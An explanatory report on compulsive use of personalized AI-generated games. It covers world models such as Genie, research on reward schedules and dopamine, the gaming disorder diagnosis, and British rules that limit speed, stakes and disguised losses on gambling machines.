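# Compulsive use of personalized generative games: mechanisms, measures of harm and regulatory precedents

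## What personalized generative games are and what counts as compulsive use

In a personalized generative game, an AI model generates scenes, characters or events during play and adapts them to the player. Recent versions rely on a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene changes after each action, which lets it generate a playable world in real time. Google opened its latest world model, Genie 4, to paying subscribers in November 2026. Text-only versions came earlier, such as AI Dungeon (2019), in which a language model writes an adventure story in reply to whatever the player types.

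The worry about such games is compulsive use, which a person struggles to control and continues despite harm. Generated worlds are too new for anyone to have followed their players for years, so most of the evidence comes from older products, and much of the research is on gambling machines and loot boxes. A gambling machine is an electronic gaming machine, such as a slot machine or its online equivalent, that takes stakes and pays out at random. A loot box is an in-game purchase, made directly or through virtual currency, whose contents the game picks at random. How much of this evidence applies to generated worlds depends partly on how those worlds work.

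### How a world model produces a playable scene

A player begins with a description, an image or both. Genie 2, an early model in the series, starts from a single prompt image (Google DeepMind, 2024). Google's later web app, built on Genie 3, gives the player more control over the start. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes a step where an image model previews the world and the player edits the preview, defines a character and chooses a first-person or third-person view before entering.

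From there the model works one frame at a time. It takes the prompt, the frames so far and the player's latest input, such as a key press or a turn of the camera, and predicts the next frame. It then adds that frame to the history and repeats the process. Formally, the model draws each new frame from a probability distribution *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *c*, *x*₁…*x*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ), where *c* is the prompt, *x* stands for frames and *a* for actions. Two players who start from the same picture but press different keys soon see different worlds. Genie 3 ran at 24 frames per second, or roughly one frame every 42 milliseconds (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*).

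Keeping new frames consistent with earlier ones is the hard part. When a player walks back to a building after a minute, the model has to draw on frames some 1,400 steps back, and it has to do this several times a second while new input arrives. Genie 3's visual memory reached back about one minute. Errors also build up because every flawed frame becomes input to later ones, which is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter rate this kind of generation as generally harder than producing an entire video. A model with too little memory cannot keep a world consistent even briefly. The programmer Willison noted in *Genie 2* that Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft* from Decart and Etched, lost the player's location and generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down.

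Conventional games avoid this problem because the game engine, the software that runs the game, stores the state of the world. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. An engine records that the door is locked and keeps that record until something changes it, but a world model has to generate the door again when the player returns.

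Game engines, rather than world models, produce the procedurally generated levels in *Minecraft* and *No Man's Sky*. A programmer writes an algorithm that turns a number, called a seed, into terrain, and the same seed in the same version of the game always gives the same terrain. If the algorithm also places treasure, anyone with the code can look up how often a rare item should appear. A world model on its own has no table of these odds. Its probabilities are contained in learned weights, so the practical way to find out how often a treasure chest appears is to play many times and count.

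Text role-play run by a language model is closer to a game generated by a world model. The language model extends a transcript much as a world model extends a sequence of frames, and both can draw on only a limited history. They differ mainly in pace, since text role-play waits for the player to read and type while a world model keeps producing frames. Text role-play that responds to the individual player meets the definition of a personalized generative game. An ordinary procedural level does not, because no AI model generates it during play and its seed does not depend on who is playing.

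A playable world is not yet a full game. Genie 3 simulates the results of a player's actions but receives no information about the player's goals. In *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了*, Liu (刘, 2026) cites an interview in which Zhang Junbo, then head of Unity's Chinese business, made a similar point about this whole class of models, doubting that one sentence could produce a game. According to the article, a game also needs rules, number systems, interaction logic and long-term operation. These missing parts matter to this report because they usually include scores, prices and prizes.

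### Genie 4 in late 2026

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented it as a real-time simulation with its own audio, better physics, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. Only selected testers had access at first. On 18 November Google opened it to eligible subscribers of AI Ultra, its top consumer plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, according to the Japanese news digest らぼまる (2026, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*). Price has kept the audience small. The Ultra subscription cost $250 a month in February, when Genie 3 was the model on offer (Starling Lab, 2026).

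A day after the subscriber launch, Google released Genie 4 to developers through the Gemini API, with interactive worlds at 720p, the same resolution as Genie 3 (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). This release may matter more for games because other companies can now build products on the model, and they will choose their own rewards, prices and session design.

The usual figure for duration is two minutes. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that the model can keep a scene consistent for that long, double the limit for Genie 3. This figure doesn't measure how long a person can play. Google's Genie 3 app stopped each generation at 60 seconds, but Starling Lab noted that users could re-enter the same world afterwards. Short sessions are not a safeguard in themselves, since one round on a slot machine takes only seconds.

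Genie 4 adds generated music, background noise and character dialogue, and the dialogue responds to events in the scene. Players can also type changes while the world is running, such as different weather, another camera position, or an extra person or object. Google showed this kind of live editing with Genie 3 in 2025 but left it out of the January 2026 app.

For complicated prompts, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps run the scene. It breaks the goal into steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 produces them, checks whether each step has happened and revises the plan if the player intervenes. Liu compares it to a film director. In another demonstration, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, planned a game of checkers for a simulated humanoid robot and passed text instructions to Genie 4. Google's research director Tejas Kulkarni expects more such "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes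 code and text that Genie turns into a simulation, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by Slashdot in *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

Generated worlds still become less consistent over longer sessions. Google acknowledges that details and objects can change as a simulation runs on, after several rounds of complex edits, or while the player keeps moving. Popular AI collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's launch footage, including a castle tower that turned from square to round within about eleven seconds and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet although the prompt specified none. These are casual observations of edited clips, so they give no failure rate. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (Ma, 2026) found a similar problem in a more systematic test of related systems. It used 360-degree video, which records what lies outside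 the viewer's field of view, to check whether models kept track of objects that were out of view. Consistency held for a short time and fell sharply once an object had left the view.

Drift limits what designers can build today. A game in which the player's house must still be there tomorrow, or a collection grows over months, needs stored state. The hybrid designs that Kulkarni describes could provide it, with ordinary code keeping the inventory while the world model draws the scene.

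### Three degrees of personalization

"Personalized" covers three quite different arrangements, and the risk of compulsive use probably differs between them.

In personalization on request, the player asks for something, such as "a harbour town in the rain, full of smugglers", and the game generates it. Adaptation to the record goes further by using telemetry, the log of play and spending that a game or platform keeps automatically, to decide what comes next. If the log shows that this player tends to quit during sailing scenes and linger over conversations, the system adds more smugglers to talk to in the harbour. Optimization for an engagement objective adds a target, such as increasing playing time, return visits or spending. The system tries variations and keeps those that increase the chosen measure. Nobody has to decide that conversation is good for this player, or even know that conversation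 causes the increase.

Genie 4, as Google sells it, offers personalization at the user's request. Google's announcements describe prompts, live edits, a gallery of worlds and an agent that helps users build what they have in mind. They don't mention adaptation to a player's past behaviour or an engagement objective. The announcements are weak evidence about what happens inside the company, but they are the best available description of the product.

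Conventional games commonly adapt to the player's record. *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 shooter from Valve, adjusted the number and timing of enemies to how well its players were coping, using only hand-written code. Engagement objectives are also in commercial use. The chatbot company Chai Research, for instance, has trained models to lengthen conversations. As far as published descriptions show, no one has yet attached such an objective to a real-time world model, but doing so may require little further engineering. Gemini already monitors the scene, plans and makes corrections to reach a goal the player typed in. A developer could set the goal for a similar controller instead.

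### Heavy use and compulsive use

Hours of play are easy to count but are a poor measure of harm. A student who plays eight hours a day through a holiday, enjoys it and stops when term begins is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. Someone who plays two hours a night, has tried repeatedly to cut down and is losing a job because of missed sleep is a compulsive user.

*Distinguishing Addiction and High Engagement in the Context of Online Game Playing* (Charlton and Danforth, 2007) supports this distinction with a survey of players of the online role-playing game *Asheron's Call*. The questions were modelled on standard signs of addiction, and the answers fell into two groups. The first group was thinking about the game a great deal, getting a buzz from it and wanting to play more, which were common among people who were simply keen. The second was conflict with other parts of life, distress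 when unable to play and relapse after attempts to stop. A player could score high on the first group and show little sign of the second.

A personalized generative game that closely matches a player's tastes should produce more enthusiasm and more hours of play even if it does no harm. Researchers could therefore infer little about compulsive use from a rise in playing time after launch without evidence about players' control over their play and its consequences.

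### The gaming disorder diagnosis and the dispute over it

The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which took effect in January 2022. The diagnosis rests on a persistent or recurrent pattern of digital gaming, online or offline, with three features:

- impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how often and how long it goes on, and when it stops;
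- increasing priority for gaming, to the point that it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities;
- continuation or escalation of gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area. Clinicians normally look for a pattern lasting at least 12 months, but they can diagnose sooner if the symptoms are severe and all other requirements are met. The criteria do not specify a number of hours played. ICD-11 has a separate entry, hazardous gaming, for play that appreciably raises the risk of harm without amounting to a disorder.

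Under the 12-month guideline, it is early to look for diagnosed cases linked to Google's worlds, because the first AI Ultra subscribers got access on 29 January 2026 and none has yet had it for a full year. It is also unclear what counts as digital gaming. A generated world with goals and scores plainly does, but one clinician might see an open-ended role-play with a single character as a game, while another might see it as a relationship with a chatbot.

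Researchers disagreed about the diagnosis before the WHO adopted it. *Scholars' Open Debate Paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder Proposal* (Aarseth, Bean, Boonen et al., 2017) argued that the research base was weak, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for substance use and gambling, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms. It also warned that a formal diagnosis would feed a moral panic and lead parents and doctors to treat healthy children for playing games. *Including Gaming Disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab, Billieux et al., 2018) replied that clinics were already seeing patients with serious impairment, and that a recognized diagnosis would help those patients get treatment and help researchers study them.

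The objection that heavy play may just be a hobby is strongest against checklists that count enthusiasm as a symptom. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study. A diagnosis required five of nine criteria, which included preoccupation and a need for ever more playing time. Those two criteria resemble what Charlton and Danforth had found among keen players. ICD-11 leaves both out of its core features and requires distress or impairment, which answers much of the objection in principle. Applying that requirement is less certain, because someone still has to judge whether a teenager's falling grades come from the game.

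The harder disagreement is about cause. Some people play for long hours because they are depressed, lonely or anxious, and their gaming may be a symptom or a way of coping. *How Can We Conceptualize Behavioural Addiction Without Pathologizing Common Behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2017) proposed not calling a behaviour an addiction if another disorder explains it better or if it is a coping strategy. Defenders of the diagnosis can answer that doctors diagnose alcohol dependence in depressed patients without settling which problem came first. That is reasonable in a clinic, where the patient needs help either way. A regulator has more need to know the cause, because banning a design feature will do little for players whose problems have another cause.

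## How unpredictable rewards keep behaviour going

Critics of games often blame compulsive use on the reward schedule, the rule that decides which actions bring a reward and when. The idea comes from animal research. For *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in small chambers where pecking a disc could release grain, and recorded tens of thousands of hours of pecking under different rules.

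There are four basic schedules. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many times the animal acts. On an interval schedule, the first action after a certain period has passed brings the reward, and earlier actions bring nothing. The number of actions or the length of the period can be fixed, or it can vary around an average.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Typical pattern in animals | Example in a game |
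|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A pause after each reward, then a fast run to the next | Ten wolf pelts buy a cloak |
| Variable ratio | After a number of actions that varies around an average | Fast, steady responding with little pausing | Any wolf may drop a rare gem |
| Fixed interval | On the first action after a set time | A long pause, then faster responding as the time approaches | A chest refills every four hours |
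| Variable interval | On the first action after a time that varies around an average | Slower but steady responding | A shop restocks at irregular times |

Ratio schedules encourage speed because responding faster earns more rewards in the same time. Killing wolves twice as fast earns a player about twice as many gems per hour, but checking the shop twice as often turns up little extra stock.

Gambling machines use a random-ratio schedule, a special case of the variable-ratio schedule in which every play has the same chance of winning, whatever happened before. Most waits for a win are short, but there is no upper limit. Laboratory variable-ratio schedules usually have one, as James, O'Malley and Tunney explain in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (2016). Studies comparing the two types of schedule have found no clear difference in behaviour.

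### Why occasional rewards make behaviour slow to stop

When rewards end, animals gradually stop responding, a process called extinction. Extinction usually takes longer if the rewards came only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* reports that it occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

The simplest mathematical account of reward learning doesn't explain the effect. In that account, an animal or person holds an expectation *V* of the reward and corrects it after each attempt:

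*V* becomes *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward received, say 1 for a prize and 0 for nothing, and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If *a* = 0.2 and a player starts with no expectation of a prize, a first prize raises *V* from 0 to 0.2. A second raises it by a fifth of the remaining 0.8, to 0.36. A miss then lowers it to about 0.29, and another prize raises it to 0.43. Over many attempts, *V* fluctuates around the true chance of a prize.

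If the prizes stop, five misses lower the expectation *V* from 1 to 0.33 for a player who used to win every time, and from 0.1 to 0.03 for a player who used to win one time in ten. If expectation alone decided who kept playing, the player with occasional wins would quit first, but the opposite usually happens in experiments.

The rule omits the question of whether anything has changed. Someone who has always won notices the end of the prizes at the first miss, but someone used to occasional wins has seen many misses before, so the end of the prizes looks much like ordinary play. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* sets out this explanation. If each action has a 10% chance of winning a prize, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A player who began 95% sure that prizes were still available should still be about 70% sure after those 20 misses. At a 50% chance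 per action, five misses are enough to bring the same player down to 37%.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes the same idea as a count of expected rewards that did not arrive. After ten misses, an animal used to a 10% chance of reward has missed one expected reward, while an animal used to constant rewards has missed ten. Older theories give memory and emotion a larger role. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes two of them, in which a miss becomes a cue to continue either because animals learn that a run of misses often comes before a reward or because they learn to keep responding while frustrated.

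Newer evidence suggests that the effect may owe less to unpredictability than these accounts assume. An animal that gets a reward half the time usually also gets fewer rewards per minute. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, separated these two factors in mice that learned to expect sugar pellets after a sound or light. They matched the signals for pellets per minute. For instance, one signal lasted 20 seconds and always ended with a pellet, while another lasted 10 seconds and ended with a pellet half the time. In both of their extinction experiments, in which the pellets stopped, the chance of a pellet per trial had made no difference to how quickly the mice stopped responding. An earlier study they cite did find slower extinction after unpredictable rewards at matched rates, so the question is open. The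 mice in the 2025 study also received pellets without having to do anything, whereas a player has to act to earn rewards.

Extinction is rare in commercial games because a working game keeps giving rewards. The research on it is more relevant to stretches without rewards, when a player must decide whether to try again.

### What dopamine recordings add

Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and some of the cells that release it respond much as the prediction-error rule suggests. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the cells fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to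 the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal level at the time the juice was due.

Schultz and colleagues explained the move from juice to light by extending the rule over time. The error at moment *t* is *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t*+1) − *V*(*t*), where *V* now stands for all the reward expected from then on and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the light comes on, expected reward jumps, which produces a positive error. When the juice comes on time, the reward matches the expectation, so there is no error. By the same logic, the sound of a chest opening in a game could come to excite a player more than the contents.

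Dopamine neurons keep responding to a reward that remains uncertain. In *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz defended a finding from their earlier recordings of two monkeys. Each monkey saw pictures that signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice two seconds later. The less likely the juice was, the stronger the burst of activity when it came, and uncertain juice still set off a burst after thousands of pairings of picture and juice. Some neurons also became slowly more active during the two-second wait. This rise was significant in 29% of the 188 neurons when the chance of juice was 50%, compared with 9% when juice was certain.

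Fiorillo and colleagues interpret the slow rise as a signal of uncertainty. A rival interpretation is that the rise is an artefact, because prediction errors shift to earlier moments as learning proceeds and averaging many trials blurs them into a ramp. Even if Fiorillo and colleagues are right, their result is hard to combine with the argument about dry spells. Uncertainty about a single prize is greatest at even odds, whereas misses are least informative at long odds, so a designer could not maximise both effects at once.

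These recordings come from healthy animals learning ordinary tasks. A burst of dopamine during a game therefore shows that something was better than expected, and is not evidence of addiction.

### Wanting without liking

In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, and disputed that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, as popular accounts often call it. They used a chemical to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats showed the same facial reactions of pleasure as healthy animals.

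In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or declines. This would explain how someone can feel driven to play a game they no longer enjoy. It also means that a developer can't tell from how often a player returns whether they are having fun.

The best human evidence for dopamine's part in compulsive behaviour comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 3,090 of them. About 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine, had a problem such as compulsive gambling or buying, compared with 7% of those not taking them. The survey can't rule out other differences between the groups, but doctors also see such problems fade when patients reduce the dose. A drug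 that acts directly on dopamine receptors is a far stronger intervention than a game, and nobody has shown that unpredictable rewards in games sensitize players the way drugs may.

### Whether faster rewards teach faster

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that more rewards per hour did not mean more learning per hour. The basic learning rule implies that they should, since each reward moves *V* a little further. In the experiment, thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got a drop of sugar water. One group had about a minute between rewards and another had ten minutes. A mouse counted as having learned once it began licking at the tone, before the sugar arrived.

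Mice with one-minute gaps between rewards needed an average of 94 pairings of tone and sugar to learn the link, while mice with ten-minute gaps needed about nine. The total training time was about the same, so the second group learned just as fast with about a tenth of the rewards. Groups with gaps of 30 seconds and five minutes fitted the same pattern. In the rule, *a* grows in proportion to the time between rewards instead of staying constant, so mice learn ten times as much from each reward when the gap is ten times as long.

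The same held when Burke and colleagues made rewards less likely. When sugar followed only half the tones, the mice needed about 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, because each reward came after a longer wait. When sugar followed one tone in ten, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards. Although they learned from fewer rewards, mice in the 50% group licked less than half as often at the tone by the end of training as mice that always got sugar.

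In one of their control experiments, some mice in the ten-minute condition also got chocolate milk at random moments between the sugar rewards. If the brain timed all rewards together, these mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn about the sugar. They needed 12, which suggests that the brain tracks the timing of different rewards largely separately. Nobody has tested whether people learn in the same way. If they do, a game could keep adding new kinds of reward without much slowing how quickly players learn about each one.

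The finding weakens the claim that rapid rewards are dangerous because they teach faster. When rewards came between 30 seconds and ten minutes apart, the length of the gap made no difference to the total time mice took to learn. This doesn't show that rapid games are safe, because a fast gambling machine also lets players make more bets and lose more money in an hour, however fast they learn. Designers also can't assume that the rule holds for a daily login bonus. At gaps of an hour, mice took 3.6 pairings to learn instead of the 1.3 that the rule predicted.

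Burke's mice were also passive, since the sugar came whatever they did. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes an experiment closer to a game, in which mice ran down a virtual corridor to reach sugar. Their dopamine response to the start of the corridor was larger when the gaps between runs were longer. However, the mice ran about equally fast whether the gaps were long or short, so the larger dopamine response did not come with greater effort.

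### From animals to people

People don't always behave like pigeons on these schedules, partly because they listen to instructions and form theories. *Uninstructed Human Responding* (Matthews, Shimoff, Catania and colleagues, 1977) tested students in pairs. One student's key presses earned points on a variable-ratio schedule. Points became available to the other student at the same moments, but on an interval schedule, so pressing faster earned nothing extra. Students on the ratio schedule pressed faster, as animals do, when both had discovered the key press for themselves, but the difference was no longer reliable when an experimenter had shown them what to do. Game tutorials, guides and other players' advice may weaken schedule effects in the same way.

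People are slower to give up a behaviour after rewards stop if it was rewarded only occasionally. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported this in 1939 from experiments on eye blinks, but *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* points out that most later tests used animals. James and colleagues tested it with 122 people, mostly young adults, on a simulated slot machine. Each play cost 3p and the average win was 20p. Participants won on either 30% or 70% of plays, with a gap of three or ten seconds between plays. Once participants had £10, the researchers secretly stopped the payouts for the last 50 rounds and counted how often they chose to gamble rather than skip.

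Those used to fewer wins kept gambling for much longer. For people with average scores on the questionnaires, the researchers' statistical model gives these approximate numbers of gambles in the 50 rounds:

| | 3-second gap | 10-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on 30% of plays | 19 | 26 |
| Wins on 70% of plays | 8 | 6 |

The win rate had a large effect, and the extra persistence with longer gaps was small to medium. But while the machine was still paying out, people with more wins gambled more often. A schedule that keeps people playing through a losing streak is therefore not necessarily the one they play most often while it is paying out.

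Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about real gambling from this result. Players made money even at the lower win rate, whereas they lose money over time on commercial machines. Because everyone played until they had £10, people in the 30% groups must also have made many more plays before the wins stopped, so longer practice may explain some of their persistence.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test outside the laboratory. It analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people, treating each post as a lever press and its likes as the reward. In its model, people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting, so they should post sooner when likes have been plentiful. This model fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than one in which likes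 made no difference. Users posted about eight hours sooner (18%) when their recent rate of likes was high.

The team then ran an experiment to test cause and effect. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes to what looked like a social network, and the researchers controlled how many likes each post got. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

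This is good evidence that likes influence posting, but people often cite it for more than it shows. The experiment changed the average number of likes and kept them unpredictable throughout, so it did not test whether unpredictability matters. Lindström and colleagues also state that their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) has since challenged Lindström's model by comparing seven explanations of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best explanation combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response, and it fitted the data better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied somewhat more on habit. Neither habit nor reward learning was related to the users' wellbeing, although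 the questionnaire measured happiness and would have been less sensitive to distress.

If heavy players resemble heavy posters, changing the rewards may do little for the people who play most. Turner and colleagues suggest that changes to the interface might work better for habitual users. The comparison is loose, since posting every day or two is very different from playing continuously for hours.

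### What a schedule alone cannot explain

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes intermittent reward as the norm in natural environments. Anglers, birdwatchers and scientists all put up with long runs of failure between successes, and few of them come to harm. Fishing and slot machines both offer unpredictable rewards, so unpredictability alone can't explain why slot machines cause more trouble.

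The schedule also can't explain why people respond so differently to the same machine. Most people who play slot machines don't develop a gambling disorder, although the same odds apply to everyone. In the experiment by James and colleagues, more impulsive people gambled for longer after the wins stopped. People who were more depressed did too, but only in the group with frequent wins and short gaps. The groups had about 30 people each, so the finding on depression needs repeating, but it fits the older observation that some people play to escape a low mood. Their reward may be relief, which lasts as long as the game holds their attention, whether or not they win.

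The differences between fishing and gambling suggest what to examine besides unpredictable rewards. An angler can cast only so often, pays little for each attempt and stops when it gets dark. A gambling machine takes a new stake every few seconds, is available online at any hour, and adds effects such as near misses and losses disguised as wins.

A direct test of the "variable reward" explanation would give two groups the same game with the same average rewards, but make the rewards predictable for only one group. Researchers would then follow the players for months and ask about hours played, failed attempts to stop, and harm to work, sleep or relationships. None of the experiments described here did this. They measured pecks, licks, button presses and the timing of posts, mostly over minutes or days.

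Without such a test, there is little basis for restricting rewards merely because they are unpredictable. A rule that did so would also cover dice, card games and most sport.

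## How gambling machines prolong play, and the rules written against each feature

Speed and presentation set gambling machines apart from other sources of unpredictable reward.

A random number generator decides each result on a slot machine. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a typical generator that runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. The value at the moment the player bets determines the result, and the spinning reels only display it. Designers can therefore change nearly everything the player sees, hears and does without affecting the odds.

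Britain is a good case study because its regulator, the Gambling Commission, has written a separate rule against most of these features. It began with online slots, which had by far the highest average loss per player of any online gambling product, according to The Independent's *Gambling companies ordered to slow down addictive online slot machines*. The slot rules took effect in October 2021. The Commission later extended some of them to other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack, and lists the extended rules in *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*. RTS stands for the remote gambling and software technical standards, the rulebook for online games.

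### Speed, stakes and the hourly loss

The cost of playing depends on the stake, the speed and the return to player, which is the share of all stakes that the machine pays back over the long run:

expected loss per hour = stake × plays per hour × (1 − return to player)

Someone who stakes £2 every 2.5 seconds on a game with a 95% return makes 1,440 plays in an hour. The stakes total £2,880, and the expected loss is 5% of that, or £144. At one play every 5 seconds, the expected loss is £72. The player needs less than £2,880 to do this because most of the money comes back as small payouts and is staked again. *Gaming machine categories*, a guide to British machines, describes return to player as an average over a large number of games, so a single hour can end far above or below that average.

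The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14* limits how often a player can start a game. It requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slot game and the start of the next, and at least 5 seconds for other online casino games. A roulette wheel may stop sooner, as long as the next spin can't begin until the 5 seconds are up. The Commission exempted bingo and poker between players because those games already last longer.

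Other British rules limit the stake. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on betting-shop roulette machines, also called fixed-odds betting terminals, from £100 to £2. In April 2025 it capped online slots at £5 a spin, and in May 2025 it set a £2 cap for players aged 18 to 24. The 2025 caps don't cover online roulette or blackjack.

The formula shows what these limits mean for someone who always bets the maximum at the fastest legal speed. The calculation assumes a 95% return for slots and 97.3% for roulette, the return on a single-zero wheel.

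| Game | Maximum stake | Shortest time per play | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette machine before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £486 |
| The same machine since then | £2 | 20 seconds | £9.72 |
| Online slot, player aged 25 or over | £5 | 2.5 seconds | £360 |
| Online slot, player aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £144 |

Old betting-shop machines were slow, but they could cost players more per hour than online slots can today. A limit of one game every five seconds would not have affected them.

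It is harder to establish whether speed also changes how people behave. In the largest experiment, reported in *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave £4 each to 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette before. Everyone played a commercial roulette game with a £2 maximum stake. One group played at the game's normal speed, with about 21 seconds between spins according to CQUniversity, where Newall worked. The other group could spin only once a minute.

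The slower group bet less in total because its members made far fewer spins, though they may have placed somewhat larger bets. They also spent more time gambling, according to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*. A speed limit can therefore save players money but take up more of their time, which matters for any product whose main harm to players is lost time.

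*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed nine experiments and two qualitative studies. Gamblers usually found faster games more exciting, but the effects on their behaviour were inconsistent. The most realistic test took place in hotels and clubs in New South Wales, where researchers modified working machines and observed 779 gamblers. Slowing the machines from 3.5 to 5 seconds per play made no significant difference to how long people played, how many bets they made or how much they lost. People using machines with a maximum bet of one Australian dollar played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money.

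Speed may matter more to people who already have a gambling problem. One Danish experiment in the review compared 15 pathological gamblers with 15 other gamblers. At two seconds per play, 60% of the pathological gamblers kept playing until someone told them to stop, compared with 7% of the others. At three seconds the figures were 40% and 20%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a group of 15, 7% is one person, so the apparent change between two and three seconds could easily be chance. In a Norwegian experiment with students, delays of 0.4, 1.7 or 3 seconds before the result made no overall difference to bet size, but students with some gambling problems bet more than the others when the delay was shortest.

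Some evidence also suggests that faster play directly reduces self-control. Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020) describes an experiment in which 50 regular gamblers without a gambling problem played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back their response whenever a certain colour appeared, and they did this worse at faster speeds. However, holding back a button press is a narrow kind of self-control and quite different from deciding to stop gambling.

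The strongest argument for speed limits is that halving the speed of play halves the expected loss if the stake and session length stay the same, regardless of any psychological effect. The evidence that an extra second or two between plays helps people stop is much weaker.

### Losses disguised as wins

On an old slot machine with three reels and one winning line, a spin either won or lost. Modern machines let the player bet on many lines at once. If one line pays 25 credits on a spin that cost 75, the player has lost 50 credits, but the machine lights up the winning symbols, counts up the payout and plays its win sounds. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) named these outcomes in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*.

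They obtained the design documents of a real game, *Lucky Larry's Lobstermania*, through a freedom of information request and analysed all 259,440,000 possible results.

| Lines played | Wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A player who bets on one line sees a win about once in 20 spins. Betting on all 15 lines produces win effects on about one spin in three, but more than half of those spins lose money.

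Dixon and his team then tested players' physical reactions. They recruited students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year, because experienced gamblers might already have learned to respond to the sounds. Each student played a real *Lobstermania* machine for two 15-minute sessions, betting $3.75 a spin with the researchers' money, while electrodes measured small changes in sweating, a common measure of arousal. In the 40 students with usable recordings, losses disguised as wins produced about the same response as real wins, and both produced a larger response than ordinary losses.

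The students' heart rates, however, slowed most after real wins, so their bodies distinguished real wins from disguised losses in at least one way. Because the experiment fixed the size of the bet and the length of play, it couldn't show whether disguised losses make people play for longer.

Losses disguised as wins, which are spins that pay back less than the bet, distort players' memory of how often they won. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 players completed two blocks of 200 spins, one with sound and one without. Each block contained 28 real wins and 28 losses disguised as wins. When asked how often they had won more than they bet, players gave an average of 33 for the silent block and 36 for the block with sound. Most of those who stated a preference chose the block with sound, and five said this was because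 they had won more in it, although the winnings were equal.

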